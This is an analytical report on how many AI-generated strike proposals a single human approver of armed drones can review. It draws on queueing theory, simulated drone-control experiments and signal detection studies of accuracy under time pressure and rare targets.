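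Bocquet calls this a "dumb server" model because an intelligent person would stop taking proposals in order. If the approver skips any proposal that would lapse before the review ended, the number completed when 60 arrive an hour rises from 12 to about 29. This requires knowing how long each target will stay, so the screen should show an estimated expiry time beside each proposal. Half the proposals still go unexamined, as they would under any policy at that rate.

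### From proposals to vehicles

To convert this into a number of vehicles, choose a utilization, multiply it by μ and divide by the number of proposals each vehicle makes per hour. At 70 percent utilization and three proposals per vehicle per hour:

0.7 × 30 / 3 = 7 vehicles

The 70 percent figure is a planning threshold from earlier research, which found that operators performed worse above it. Saephan and Sadler, who report the threshold, doubt that it applies to one pilot managing many aircraft.

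Seven is less comfortable than it sounds. The mean wait is already 4.7 minutes, and whether that matters depends on the targets:

| Vehicles | Proposals per hour | Lapse if targets stay 1 minute | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 20% | 6% | under 1% |
| 7 | 21 | 31% | 13% | 1% |
| 10 | 30 | 40% | 22% | 8% |
| 20 | 60 | 59% | 51% | 50% |

These figures count a proposal as safe once its review has begun, so they somewhat understate the losses. One approver could serve ten autonomous vehicles and lose few targets if the targets are parked artillery, but would lose a fifth of them with only four autonomous vehicles if the targets are vehicles that stop for a minute. With twenty autonomous vehicles, losses are barely lower for longer-lived targets, because there are twice as many proposals as one person can review.

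The answer also depends heavily on the assumed review time and proposal rate. If each review takes five minutes, μ falls to 12 and the same calculation gives 2.8 vehicles, so in practice two. If each vehicle makes one proposal an hour instead of three, two-minute reviews allow 21 vehicles. A NASA working group that Saephan and Sadler cite makes a similar point about civil aircraft, that a pilot's workload depends more on how many events need a person than on the number of aircraft. A claim that one soldier can command fifty armed drones is therefore close to meaningless without a proposal rate and a review time.

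### An air defence operator in 1/v

When the queue is empty, real operators look at the map, and a proposal that arrives in the meantime has to wait until they look back. *Modeling Supervisory Control in the Air Defense Warfare Domain with Queueing Theory* (DiVita, Morris and Osga, 2005) models this behaviour for a US Navy air defence operator. Software posts tasks as icons on a display, and whenever the list is empty, the operator studies a tactical map. Queueing theorists call this taking a "vacation".

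If these absences average 1/v and follow an exponential distribution, the formula gains one term:

mean wait = ρ / (μ − λ) + 1/v

Interruptions of a given length add the same delay at every load. Looking away for 30 seconds at a time raises a mean wait of 4 minutes to 4.5. Briefing a commander for five minutes at a time raises it to 9, and many of the short-lived targets are gone before the approver reaches them.

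DiVita and colleagues also changed the service times. An exponential distribution makes the shortest times the most likely, which can't be right for someone who must first read the screen. They split each task into stages, starting with choosing the task, and gave each stage its own exponential time. The total time (which follows an Erlang distribution if the stages have the same average) is rarely very short and varies less, which shortens waits.

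Their third change was to sort tasks into two priority classes. Urgent tasks go ahead of routine ones, but the operator finishes the task in hand first. If R is the average time left on whatever the operator is doing when a task arrives, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the shares of time that urgent and routine tasks take up, the mean waits are:

urgent: R / (1 − ρ₁)

routine: R / ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂))

Suppose 9 of the approver's 27 proposals an hour are urgent. Ignoring vacations, R is 1.8 minutes. Urgent proposals wait 2.6 minutes on average and routine ones wait 26. The overall mean is still 18 minutes, because the priority rule only changes which proposals wait longer. With a five-minute expiry time, many of the routine targets would be gone before the approver reached them.

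The Navy researchers tested the model on a simulated 90-minute scenario set in the Sea of Japan. They analysed the first 33 minutes for one operator on a four-person team. The operator handled 46 tasks, which waited 20.27 seconds on average. The first version of the model, with one stage for choosing the task and one for doing it, predicted 24.55 seconds, an error of 17 percent. In that version, task times varied much more than the operator's did. After the researchers adjusted the number of stages to fit the operator's recorded times, the prediction was 20.31 seconds. Dropping the priority classes changed it only to 20.44 seconds, which isn't surprising because just seven of the 46 tasks were urgent.

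The error of 0.04 seconds is weaker evidence than its small size suggests. The researchers fitted the stages to the same operator whose waits they then predicted. They found the vacation time too hard to measure, so they took it from a step-by-step computer simulation of the operator. That figure, 8.46 seconds, makes up about two-fifths of the predicted wait. If the standard deviation of individual waits roughly equals their mean, an average over 46 tasks is uncertain by about three seconds either way, so some of the agreement must be luck.

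The operator was also busy only about half the time, well below the level at which waits grow sharply. Most of the tasks were routine reports about aircraft and ships. The presentation that accompanies the paper lists "engage" among the urgent tasks, but there were only seven urgent tasks in total, so the operator can't have had many attacks to consider. The study gives decent support for applying this kind of formula to a moderately busy person at a screen, but it doesn't show how many attacks that person could properly examine.

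DiVita and Morris later worked with Maria Olinda Rodas to extend the approach to one operator defending an oil platform with unmanned aircraft, boats and submersibles. In the simulation, described in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, the operator destroys an unknown contact by sending a boat to it, identifying it from a picture, assigning an underwater vehicle and ordering the attack. One target therefore adds four tasks to the operator's queue, so λ has to count tasks rather than targets.

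The same applies to a proposal that an approver sends back for another look. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models people who check AI output, treats such rework as a second stream of arrivals that can worsen congestion even if no new work comes in. Suppose that the approver with 20 proposals an hour asks for better video in one review out of five, and that each returned proposal comes back later. The approver now has 25 reviews an hour, and the mean wait before each rises from 4 minutes to 10. A careful approver should often ask for more evidence, but doing so when the queue is busy makes proposals wait longer.

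### Bursts, hard cases and tired people

DiVita and colleagues trusted random arrival the least of their assumptions. The task arrival rate changed during their scenario, and they chose the first 33 minutes because the rate happened to be steady then. Bocquet explains that arrivals tend to look random when they come from many independent sources. Ten drones over the same road aren't independent, because several of them will see an approaching convoy at the same time.

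Proposals wait much longer when they arrive in bursts, even if the total workload is the same. Suppose the average stays at 20 proposals an hour, but they arrive in groups of five. Even if the approver is free, the last proposal in a group waits through four reviews, or eight minutes. Some groups also arrive before the approver has finished the previous one, and including these, the mean wait is 16 minutes instead of 4. The simple formula is therefore probably too optimistic for swarms, perhaps by a lot.

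The mean wait also depends on how much review times vary. At 20 requests an hour and an average review of two minutes, the mean wait is 4 minutes if review times follow an exponential distribution, which already includes a good deal of variation. It would be 2 minutes if every review took exactly two minutes. If nine reviews in ten took one minute (a launcher in a field) and the tenth took eleven (a car in a village), the average would still be two minutes, but the mean wait would rise to 6.5 because each hard case would hold up the easy ones behind it.

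Evidence from drone work suggests that some requests will take much longer to review than most. In *Developing Operator Models for UAV Search Scheduling*, Bertuccelli, Beckers and Cummings used data from earlier experiments in which one operator searched images from several drones. The search times fitted a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of slow times. They note that such times vary with task difficulty and the operator's workload and skill. An average review time measured on easy targets with a fresh expert would therefore be a bad basis for staffing.

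People also tire, which can slow their work. In *Load Effect on Service Times*, Delasay, Ingolfsson and colleagues (2018) reviewed decades of research on how workload affects speed. Call centre agents slowed down after long stretches without a break, and hospital workers sped up under load but slowed when the overload lasted. Near full load, even a small slowdown makes waits much longer. If reviews lengthen from 2 minutes to 2.2 late in a shift, the mean wait at 24 proposals an hour doubles from 8 minutes to 16.

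One remedy is to hold work back until the person has recovered. *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue* (2009) proves that, in a simple model loosely based on a human operator, a rule of this kind keeps the queue stable at the highest arrival rate that any rule could sustain. This works for tasks that can wait, but if targets leave after five minutes, an approver who rests for ten will lose any that arrive at the start of the rest, unless someone else steps in.

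### People speed up when a queue forms

Fatigue at least leaves the approver's limit recognizable, only lower. Hurrying is a deeper problem for the model, which treats μ as fixed.

In the preregistered online experiments reported in *What's in a Queue?* (Kagan, 2026), people filling simulated grocery orders worked about 20 percent faster just after a new order arrived. Another group, who could not see the queue or the arrivals, had nearly the same overall speed and error rates, so slower work in quiet periods seems to have offset the bursts of effort. Saephan and Sadler's pilots also sped up, shortening their radio calls from 14.6 seconds with four aircraft to 13.6 with twelve. Neither group was approving attacks, and soldiers might behave differently. But Delasay and colleagues found such speedups in enough workplaces that a planner should expect some, though they also concluded that no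 single response to load is universal.

Some ways of speeding up approvals are harmless. Delasay and colleagues describe a 1950s study of toll booths, where drivers who had queued for longer were more likely to have their change ready. Similarly, staff could finish the damage estimate while a proposal waits, so the approver would need less time for the same review. An approver working alone with a classifier has no staff to do this and can only speed up by shortening the review.

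At 27 proposals an hour, shortening the average review from 120 seconds to 100 reduces the mean wait from 18 minutes to 5. Shortening it to 42 seconds would let the same person answer 60 proposals an hour while busy 70 percent of the time, with a mean wait of about 1.6 minutes. The formulas give a limit only for a stated length of review. They can't predict how many proposals a person will answer, because the person can choose how long to spend on each one.

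Other researchers treat the length of the review as something to optimize. In *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (2010), an operator's chance of deciding correctly depends on the time spent, while the tasks still waiting lose value. *Queue & AI* concludes that when reviewers' attention becomes scarce, checking more carefully is not necessarily the rational response. That is probably right for office work, but whether it holds for weapons depends on what the calculation counts as a loss.

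Gaver, Jacobs and Samorodnitsky (2003), in *Modeling and Analysis of Uncertain Time-Critical Tasking Problems (UTCTP)*, applied this trade-off to targets that may leave before or during service. Their basic model rewards handling targets successfully and has no separate penalty for attacking the wrong thing, so it should favour haste more than the law of war would. Even so, in one simulated case with frequent arrivals, cutting the time per target from 0.80 units to 0.47 lowered the share of targets handled successfully from 74 percent to 65 percent. The server reached more targets in time but failed on too many of them.

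## What have experiments with simulated armed drones found?

People choose how long to spend on each review, and they sometimes don't notice that a review is waiting. Researchers have studied this behaviour by putting people in charge of simulated weapons. Five of these experiments come close to the approver's job, although one of them didn't involve firing weapons.

| Experiment | People | Vehicles per person | What the person authorized |
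|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting missiles | About 40 US Navy personnel | 8, 12 or 16 missiles | New targets for missiles already in flight |
| Attacking air defences | 12, mostly cadets and officers | 4 armed aircraft | Arming and firing, or a veto within 30 seconds |
| Search munitions | 12 men employed at a US air base | 4, 8 or 16 munitions | Each attack separately, or one coordinated attack |
| Second look | 36, mostly aged 18 to 25 | 6 search aircraft | No attacks; they located objects in images |
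| Search, track and neutralize | 31, of whom the analysis used 9 | 4 vehicles, one of them armed | Missile launches and the software's plans |

Only the missile and munition experiments varied the number of vehicles. The others varied the display, the timing of requests or the options the person had.

### Sixteen missiles in flight

Originally, nobody could redirect a US Navy Tomahawk missile after launch. An upgrade let commanders send it to a new target in flight. According to *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum*, this meant designing a system of human control where none had existed.

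*Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes an experiment in which Cummings and Guerlain tested how many of these missiles one person could manage. Each participant supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles that flew themselves, with 13 or 14 people in each group. New targets appeared every two or four minutes, and the participants decided which missiles to redirect. People with 16 missiles performed significantly worse than people with 8 or 12, and understood the situation less well.

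The drop at 16 missiles appeared at both rates. Because the extra missiles brought no extra targets, a higher arrival rate can't explain it. More likely, each decision became harder, since every missile in the air is another candidate for every new target. In the queueing model, adding missiles probably lowered the service rate, μ, while the arrival rate, λ, stayed the same. Software can spare an approver this work by matching a drone to the target beforehand, but then the approver hasn't compared the alternatives.

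The planning threshold of 70 percent utilization is based partly on this experiment, which scored people on retargeting. The threshold is therefore not evidence that people working below it check targets properly.

Researchers also showed military personnel two displays for assigning missiles to missions. One listed the details of every missile and mission. The other, which would appeal to a designer who wants faster approvals, summarized them graphically and used a search algorithm to narrow the options. Cummings and colleagues report preliminary results in which users found that the detailed display gave them too much work and the graphical one too little information to understand the problem.

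### Time lost before anyone notices

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) gave each participant four aircraft and a mission to destroy enemy air defences. Nine of the 12 participants were cadets or serving officers, but none had real-world experience operating drones. After up to two hours of training, each completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13.

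The mission plan had already assigned the targets, so nobody had to identify them. The software also enforced simple rules of engagement, letting the participant arm an aircraft only when it was directly above a target and within a set time window, and fire only when it was armed and at the correct target.

Three people used each of four displays. The most basic was a table of times and targets, and the second showed the same schedule as a coloured timeline. The third added warnings about upcoming busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them. The fourth used management by exception, giving the person 30 seconds to veto each arming or firing.

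Cummings and Mitchell divided the time that aircraft spent waiting for the operator into three parts. Interaction time, from selecting an aircraft to sending it a solution, averaged 82 seconds. Queueing time, when the operator was busy with one aircraft and then went straight to the next, averaged 35 seconds. Awareness time, when an aircraft needed attention and the idle operator didn't realize it, averaged 264 seconds. Typically, the operator had forgotten to arm and fire and left the aircraft circling, or had let it fly into a danger zone.

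Awareness delays made up 63 percent of all waiting time in the quieter sessions and 72 percent in the busier ones. A simple queueing model leaves them out because it assumes the operator always knows which drones are waiting. The model of the Navy air defence operator included glances at a map, but those added only about eight seconds to the wait.

The display that warned of busy periods seems to have made matters worse. People became fixated on smoothing out the schedule and neglected aircraft that needed attention, and the computer's suggestion for removing one conflict sometimes created another. In the busier sessions, these participants lost significantly more time to poor awareness than those whose computer fired automatically. But only three people used each display, so the difference could easily be due to chance differences between participants, and the overall effect of the display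 on awareness delays was not statistically significant.

To estimate what such delays do to an operator's capacity, Cummings and Mitchell started from an existing formula for "fan-out", the number of vehicles one person can manage:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can do without attention. Take a drone that makes a proposal every 20 minutes and an approver who needs two minutes to review it. The drone can do without the approver for 18 minutes, so fan-out is 18/2 + 1, or ten drones, the number at which two-minute reviews fill the whole hour. Cummings and Mitchell add the queueing and awareness delays to the denominator:

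fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each proposal waits four minutes before the approver starts on it, the answer falls to 18/6 + 1, or four drones.

With the delays from the busier sessions, the capacity predicted by the formula fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display. Every participant had four aircraft, so nobody observed the point at which additional aircraft became too many. The formula also adds queueing time to the operator's workload, even though the operator is already working on another aircraft during that time, so it counts some work twice. That matters little here, because most of the waiting was awareness time, when the operator was idle.

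The 36 percent drop occurred under management by exception. The computer did the firing, but participants still had to notice threats and replan routes. A smaller loss of capacity is a poor argument for automatic firing, because the attack goes ahead if the operator overlooks the veto box. Cummings and Mitchell measured the delays but did not measure whether people vetoed the attacks they should have stopped.

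An approver would probably lose less time to poor awareness than these participants did, because software can signal each proposal with a box or a sound. But the software can signal only what it detects. If a family walks toward a truck that the approver approved as a target a minute ago, the software won't sound an alarm unless someone has programmed it to detect this.

Cummings and Mitchell also could not determine how long people need to reorient themselves when they switch from one aircraft to another, because they could not separate this time from the rest of the 82 seconds. An approver who receives proposals from ten different places would have to reorient almost every time, and the 20 seconds assumed earlier for reading a proposal may not be enough to include this.

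### Under seven seconds a target

In the search-munition experiment, people authorized attacks much faster and made almost no mistakes. *Manual and Cooperative Control Mission Management Methods for Wide Area Search Munitions* (Carretta, Warfield and Patzek, 2009) tested a US Air Force concept for munitions that search an area together and attack what they find. A longer Air Force report on the same work, *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Carretta, Patzek and colleagues, 2009), describes the task in more detail. Participants saw still laser-radar images of each target from the top, side, front and back. They identified the target, classed it as high or low priority and assigned a munition, with a poster of possible targets beside the laptop to help them.

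Under manual control, the operator authorized each attack separately, and the munition flew straight to its target. Under cooperative control, the operator had to authorize every pairing of munition and target before any attack began. Software then adjusted the flight paths so that all the munitions struck at nearly the same time.

| Munitions | Planning time, manual | Planning time, cooperative | Manual planning time per munition | Workload score, manual | Workload score, cooperative |
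|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39 seconds | 22 seconds | 9.9 seconds | 29 | 14 |
| 8 | 61 seconds | 36 seconds | 7.7 seconds | 39 | 15 |
| 16 | 105 seconds | 70 seconds | 6.6 seconds | 51 | 21 |

People hit nearly all the targets in every condition. With 16 munitions, they hit an average of 12.5 high-priority targets under manual control and 12.3 under cooperative control. Manual control was less efficient, mainly because planning took longer and the munitions arrived further apart in time. With 16 munitions, the typical spread in arrival times was 27 seconds under manual control and 9 seconds under cooperative control. A longer spread gives an enemy more time to react to the first explosion. None of the lost efficiency came from misjudging targets.

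At 6.6 seconds per munition (total planning time divided by the number of munitions), a person would spend about an eighteenth as long on an attack as in a two-minute review. Participants rated their confidence at 4.33 out of 5 in the hardest condition. That confidence was justified, since Carretta and colleagues recorded two false alarms in an experiment in which twelve people assigned roughly 6,000 munitions.

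But the participants did only part of an approver's job, which was to recognize a shape in a clear image. They did not have to look for civilians, read a damage estimate or consider who had the authority to strike. Their times are therefore fairly compared with the 40 seconds that the two-minute review allows for identification.

Targets were harder to find in moving video. In another experiment in the Air Force report, 16 people looked for vehicles in one or four videos from small drones. The targets stayed on screen for an average of 2.6 seconds, and people caught 72 percent of them. False alarms increased when four videos shared a small display. For small displays, the report recommends that the operator or a colleague confirm each suspected target by reviewing a snapshot or short clip. It also warns that confirming one target takes attention away from finding the next, so people may report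 targets later and miss more of them.

### Leaving a hard image for later

Most of these experiments required a decision on each target, but a real approver may want to come back to a proposal later. Bertuccelli and Cummings tested that option in *Operator Choice Modeling for Collaborative UAV Visual Search Tasks*. In an earlier simulation, the longer people searched an image, the less likely they were to find the target. Bertuccelli and Cummings suspected that people were settling for a wrong answer on hard images to move on.

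Each participant sent six aircraft to search sites, with a new site appearing every 30 seconds on average. At each site, the participant had to find a particular object, such as a fighter jet or a helicopter pad, in an overhead image. Everyone completed three 20-minute sessions. In one, they had to answer before moving on. In another, they could postpone an image, and a message suggested doing so after 25 seconds. In the third, they could also postpone, but the software automatically removed the image after 25 seconds.

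Accuracy rose from 73 percent without the option to 80 percent with the suggestion and 78 percent with automatic removal. Searches became two to three seconds shorter on average. Wrong answers per session fell from about nine to five with the suggestion and to four with automatic removal, partly because people made fewer decisions.

Most of the benefit came from skipping images. Participants never looked again at about two in five of the images they left after a first look. The error rate rose from 23 percent on the first look to 42 percent on the second and 63 percent on the third. Bertuccelli and Cummings think that participants felt pressure to answer when a familiar image came back, and were willing to make a mistake to get rid of it.

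The rising error rates probably make second looks seem worse than they are, because the images that came back were ones participants had already struggled with. Still, participants saw the same picture each time, so there was little reason to expect a better answer. A second look is more likely to help if a drone has since photographed the target from a different side. Bertuccelli and Cummings suggest letting people skip an image permanently, or passing it to a teammate.

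Skipping suits the approval of attacks well, at least under management by consent. But participants who looked again more often found fewer of the available targets, and they had been told to find as many as possible. The participant who postponed the most images had worked with real drones. That experience may have taught them to distrust quick answers, though one person is little evidence.

### An operator who always says yes

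In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues compared people who questioned a computer's plans with an operator who accepted all of them. Participants supervised a helicopter drone, a fixed-wing drone, an uncrewed boat and an armed aircraft, while software assigned tasks to the vehicles. Participants labelled each target as hostile, unknown or friendly, and approved missile launches after a text message gave them permission to fire. Every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, the software offered a new plan for them to approve.

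For the comparison, one person played a "perfectly obedient" operator in 27 ten-minute sessions. This operator accepted every plan, usually in less than half a second, and never suggested a place to search.

The participants in the main analysis changed about 30 percent of the plans. They covered up to 30 percent more ground than the obedient operator and found up to 50 percent more targets, but they did not neutralize more hostile targets. After someone labelled a target hostile, fixed rules governed the rest of the process, and the armed aircraft followed the target until the order to fire arrived.

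Cummings and colleagues found no benefit from collaboration in the number of targets destroyed. They still list neutralization among the tasks that benefited, because a human made the grave final decision. That may be a good reason to keep a human in the role, but a commander couldn't tell from the number of targets destroyed whether an approver had thought about the plans or just clicked on them.

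The 50 percent improvement is based on only nine of the 31 participants. The other 22 ignored the software's prompts or followed them only some of the time, and the analysis left them out. The nine were the best performers, played more video games than average and had no military experience. Participants with military experience tended to dislike uncrewed vehicles. An armed force that expects the same improvement from its own soldiers is therefore relying on results from people quite unlike them.

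The nine participants searched less ground and found fewer targets when a new plan arrived every 30 seconds than when one arrived every 120 seconds, although they were busy only 44 percent of the time on average. Interruptions may partly explain this, but the obedient operator's vehicles also covered more ground when plans came less often, probably because the vehicles had more time to search between tasks.

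### From the simulator to a real approver

Mary Cummings worked on four of the five experiments, so they are less independent than they appear from the list of names. Most of the samples were small, training lasted from ten minutes to two hours, and no test session described lasted longer than half an hour. People working an eight-hour shift would get more practice but also have much more time to get bored.

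Experienced operators might manage more vehicles. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* concludes that one experienced operator could efficiently supervise up to 15 drones with suitable automation and displays. However, the task was to monitor the health of the aircraft, so the figure does not indicate how many armed drones one person could authorize to attack. The researchers ran a second study, with ten veterans, because a real mission also involves managing sensors and payloads.

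No lives were at stake in these simulations, and it is hard to say which way that biases the results. Approvers may look for longer when they know that a mistake will kill a family, or for less time when their own unit is under fire. The clear rules in these experiments probably made the measured capacities too high for attacks among civilians. Participants could act quickly because the experimenters had already settled the questions that take an approver longest, such as whether a car belongs to an aid worker.

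The experiments are also poor tests of whether people refuse attacks they should not approve. In the second-look study, every image contained a target, so it was never correct to answer that there was none. The search-munition papers do not report how many false targets participants could have attacked. Carretta and colleagues could not analyse false alarms because there were only two errors in total. The study with the obedient operator reports how many hostile targets people destroyed but not how many friendly ones.

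Scoring people by how many targets they find or hit rewards haste. Suppose 60 proposals arrive in an hour and three are invalid. Someone who approves them all without looking hits 57 valid targets and attacks three wrong ones. Someone who spends two minutes on each and never makes a mistake gets through 30 and hits about 28 valid targets. If only hits count, the person who never looked scores twice as high. The careful person comes out ahead only if each wrong attack loses at least about ten points.

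Experimenters can make careful checking worthwhile by having the machine err more often. *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, a 2024 study of trust in automated monitoring, used software that gave alerts about suspicious aircraft and weapons, and set its reliability at 50, 70, 80 or 90 percent. At 50 percent, a person who always follows the software is wrong half the time. The participants weren't approving strikes, but the same design would work with software that proposes them.

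## What happens to an operator's accuracy as requests come faster?

An approver who cuts each review from two minutes to 30 seconds can answer 120 proposals an hour instead of 30. Some of the faster answers will be wrong, and a wrong answer can mean attacking a family's car or letting a rocket launcher drive away. These errors have very different consequences, but a single accuracy figure counts them the same. Signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1950s partly to describe people watching radar screens, counts them separately.

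### Four outcomes and two numbers

| | Approver says yes | Approver says no |
|---|---|---|
| Valid proposal | Correct approval | Wrongful refusal |
| Invalid proposal | False approval | Correct refusal |

Suppose the approver sums up everything on the screen as one score for how much the object looks like a lawful target. Valid proposals score higher on average than invalid ones, but the two bell curves of scores overlap because a lorry under a net can look very like a launcher. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. At d′ = 0, the approver can't tell valid proposals from invalid ones.

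The criterion, c, is the score above which the approver says yes, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. An approver with c = 0 favours neither answer. A negative c means approving on weak evidence, and a positive c means demanding strong evidence. Together the two numbers give the approval rates:

share of valid proposals approved = Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of invalid proposals approved = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

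Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With d′ = 2 and c = 0, the approver accepts 84 percent of valid proposals and 16 percent of invalid ones.

Time pressure could change d′, c, or both. An operator with less time gathers less evidence, which lowers d′. They may also become more willing to say yes, which lowers c and can happen without any loss of skill.

### Ninety valid proposals and ten invalid ones

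Take 100 proposals, of which 90 are valid and 10 are not, and an approver who wants to make as few errors as possible. A score of x is exp(d′x) times as common among valid proposals as among invalid ones. Valid proposals are nine times as numerous to begin with, so the odds that this one is valid are 9 × exp(d′x). Saying yes is the better bet whenever those odds exceed one, which puts the criterion at

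c = ln(1/9) / d′

The table uses assumed d′ values of 2 for an unhurried approver and 1 for a hurried one. Nobody has measured either value for approvals of real attacks.

| Approver | d′ | c | Invalid proposals approved, of 10 | Valid proposals refused, of 90 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried, fewest errors | 2 | −1.10 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| Hurried, same criterion as before | 1 | −1.10 | 7.3 | 5.0 | 12.2 |
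| Hurried, fewest errors | 1 | −2.20 | 9.6 | 0.3 | 9.9 |
| Unhurried, false approvals count ninefold | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 15.9 |
| Hurried, false approvals count ninefold | 1 | 0 | 3.1 | 27.8 | 30.9 |

In the third row, the approver says yes to 99 of the 100 proposals. Someone who approved all 100 without looking would make 10 errors, so looking prevents only one error in about 750 proposals. When the evidence is poor and the machine is usually right, approving nearly everything produces the fewest errors, so even a careful approver who isn't in awe of the machine may do it.

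If the approver kept the old criterion, poorer evidence would raise false approvals from 5.4 to 7.3. Lowering the criterion raises them further, to 9.6, which means about two more attacks on invalid targets. It also reduces total errors from 12.2 to 9.9, because the approver rejects fewer valid targets.

Minimizing total errors treats letting a truck escape as equally bad as killing a family. If one false approval counts as much as w wrongful refusals, the best criterion becomes ln(w/9)/d′. At w = 9 this is zero, which gives the last two rows. False approvals fall to 1.6, or 3.1 for the hurried approver, who now refuses 28 of the 90 valid targets. At w = 100, the hurried approver should refuse almost everything, including all but two or three of the valid targets. When the evidence is poor, a sensible approver therefore tends toward approving or refusing nearly everything, depending on the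 weight given to false approvals. If the commander never states that weight, the approver has to guess it.

As the machine becomes more accurate, the approver catches a smaller share of its invalid proposals. If 99 percent of proposals are valid, an error-minimizing approver with d′ = 2 stops only 10 percent of the invalid ones, compared with nearly half with the less accurate machine. Wrong attacks still fall, from 54 per 1,000 proposals to about 9.

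The theory doesn't include time, so we have to assume how d′ depends on it. In the simplest models of how evidence builds up, d′ grows with the square root of the time spent looking. An approver with a d′ of 2 after two minutes would then have a d′ of 1 after 30 seconds. If one in ten proposals is invalid, the error-minimizing approver makes 1.6 false approvals an hour at 30 proposals an hour and 11.5 at 120, so quadrupling the rate of proposals increases false approvals about sevenfold.

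### Less time to look

Some of the closest tests of this reasoning come from research on passport control. In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2017), 80 students decided whether each of 200 pairs of photographs showed the same person. The target pace ranged from 10 seconds a pair to 2. A row of icons showed how many people were still queueing, and a needle moved into a red zone if the student fell behind. Students could spend longer on a hard pair and make up the time later, much as an approver can. Each block of 40 pairs contained only three mismatches, which made them about as rare as the invalid proposals in the example.

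Letting someone through as a match is equivalent to approving a request. Students' sensitivity (d′) was significantly lower at 4 and 2 seconds per pair than at 10, and at 2 seconds they caught only 58 percent of the impostors. They took about as long per pair when allowed 6 or 8 seconds as when allowed 10, so an approver given more time may not use it either. In an earlier experiment with easier photographs, *Matching Faces Against the Clock* (Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues, 2016), no student averaged more than 4 seconds per pair, even with 10 available. Sensitivity still fell at the fastest paces, though the point where it began to fall varied.

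An approver also has to search the picture for people who should not be there, a task closer to screening luggage. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds to find a gun or knife in an X-ray image, which they uncovered piece by piece with a mouse. Sensitivity was 2.81 with 10 seconds and 1.96 with 5. That drop is close to the one from 2 to 1 in the worked example, though the luggage task was much simpler.

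Correctly clearing a bag took 5.3 seconds on average, while finding a weapon took 2.8. Searchers can stop when they see a weapon, but they have to check the whole image to be sure there isn't one. Time pressure mostly shortened the searches of harmless bags, as people decided that nothing was there after examining less of the image. The equivalent for an approver is deciding that no civilians are present, which lets an attack go ahead. Hurried searchers also did worse when the weapon was somewhere other than its usual place, while those with 10 seconds did equally well wherever it was. An approver in a hurry might therefore miss civilians who are somewhere unusual, such as on a roof.

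Pilots have made similar errors when approving a computer's proposals. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a US Army review, describe a simulation by Olson and Sarter in which airline pilots worked under management by consent, where the automation acts only after the operator agrees. When time was short, the pilots often had trouble spotting conflicts before they agreed, especially if the automation did more than they expected. In another experiment in the review, pilots under time pressure decided faster but less accurately because they did not use all the available cues. *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* (2026) reports that people consistently trade accuracy for speed across visual search tasks.

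### The drift toward yes

Besides lower sensitivity, the passport experiments showed a growing tendency to accept faces as matches as the session went on. Fysh and Bindemann balanced the fast and slow paces across the session and also sorted their results by time elapsed. Between the first block and the last, students became better at passing genuine matches (from 66 to 81 percent) and worse at catching impostors (from 74 to 53 percent). Those averages imply that their ability to tell faces apart barely changed, with a d′ of about 1 in both blocks, but that they became more willing to call two faces a match, with the criterion moving from roughly +0.1 to −0.4.

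The students knew that mismatches would be uncommon, so some drift toward answering "same person" was reasonable. But Bindemann and colleagues found the same drift even when half of the pairs were mismatches. They had some students speed up from 10 seconds per pair to 2 and others slow down from 2 to 10, and in both groups the drift was clear only in the final block. It therefore seems to come from repetition. An approver on a long shift could develop it even at a comfortable pace, and slowing the flow of proposals might not remove it.

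It is less certain whether pace itself shifts the criterion, c. In the 2017 experiment, c did not differ significantly between paces, although a bias toward "same person" was detectable at every pace except the slowest. Rieger and colleagues did find a shift. Their novices reported fewer threats under time pressure, and c moved from −0.24 to −0.05 (in this task a "yes" means "threat"). But the researchers had told participants that an unanswered image would count as "no threat", which in effect put them under management by exception, so running out of time may have produced some of the shift.

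The rarity of targets has a much larger effect. In an artificial baggage task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of bags containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent quadrupled the share of targets that people missed. Rarity also affects radiologists and airport screeners. For a person approving attacks, the rare thing to spot is an invalid proposal, or a family near the target of a valid one.

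*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers shifted toward answering "nothing there". Their criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true average is probably lower, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, and fewer than half of the eligible results came with usable data. The direction of the shift is hardly in doubt, though, and it agrees with the worked example, in which a yes is more likely to be correct when invalid proposals are rarer.

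*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports eye-tracking evidence that people look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. They therefore gather less evidence, while also requiring more of it before they report a threat. On average, d′ shows no reliable drop across 62 comparisons, although gathering less evidence would be expected to lower it. Perhaps the objects people skip would mostly have provided little information.

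In their pooled results, Caruso and colleagues also found a much larger shift when searchers were told after every image whether they had been right. Without such feedback, people who sort ambiguous items one at a time can drift the opposite way and start counting more things as the rare kind. An approver without feedback might therefore grow more suspicious of proposals rather than rubber-stamp them.

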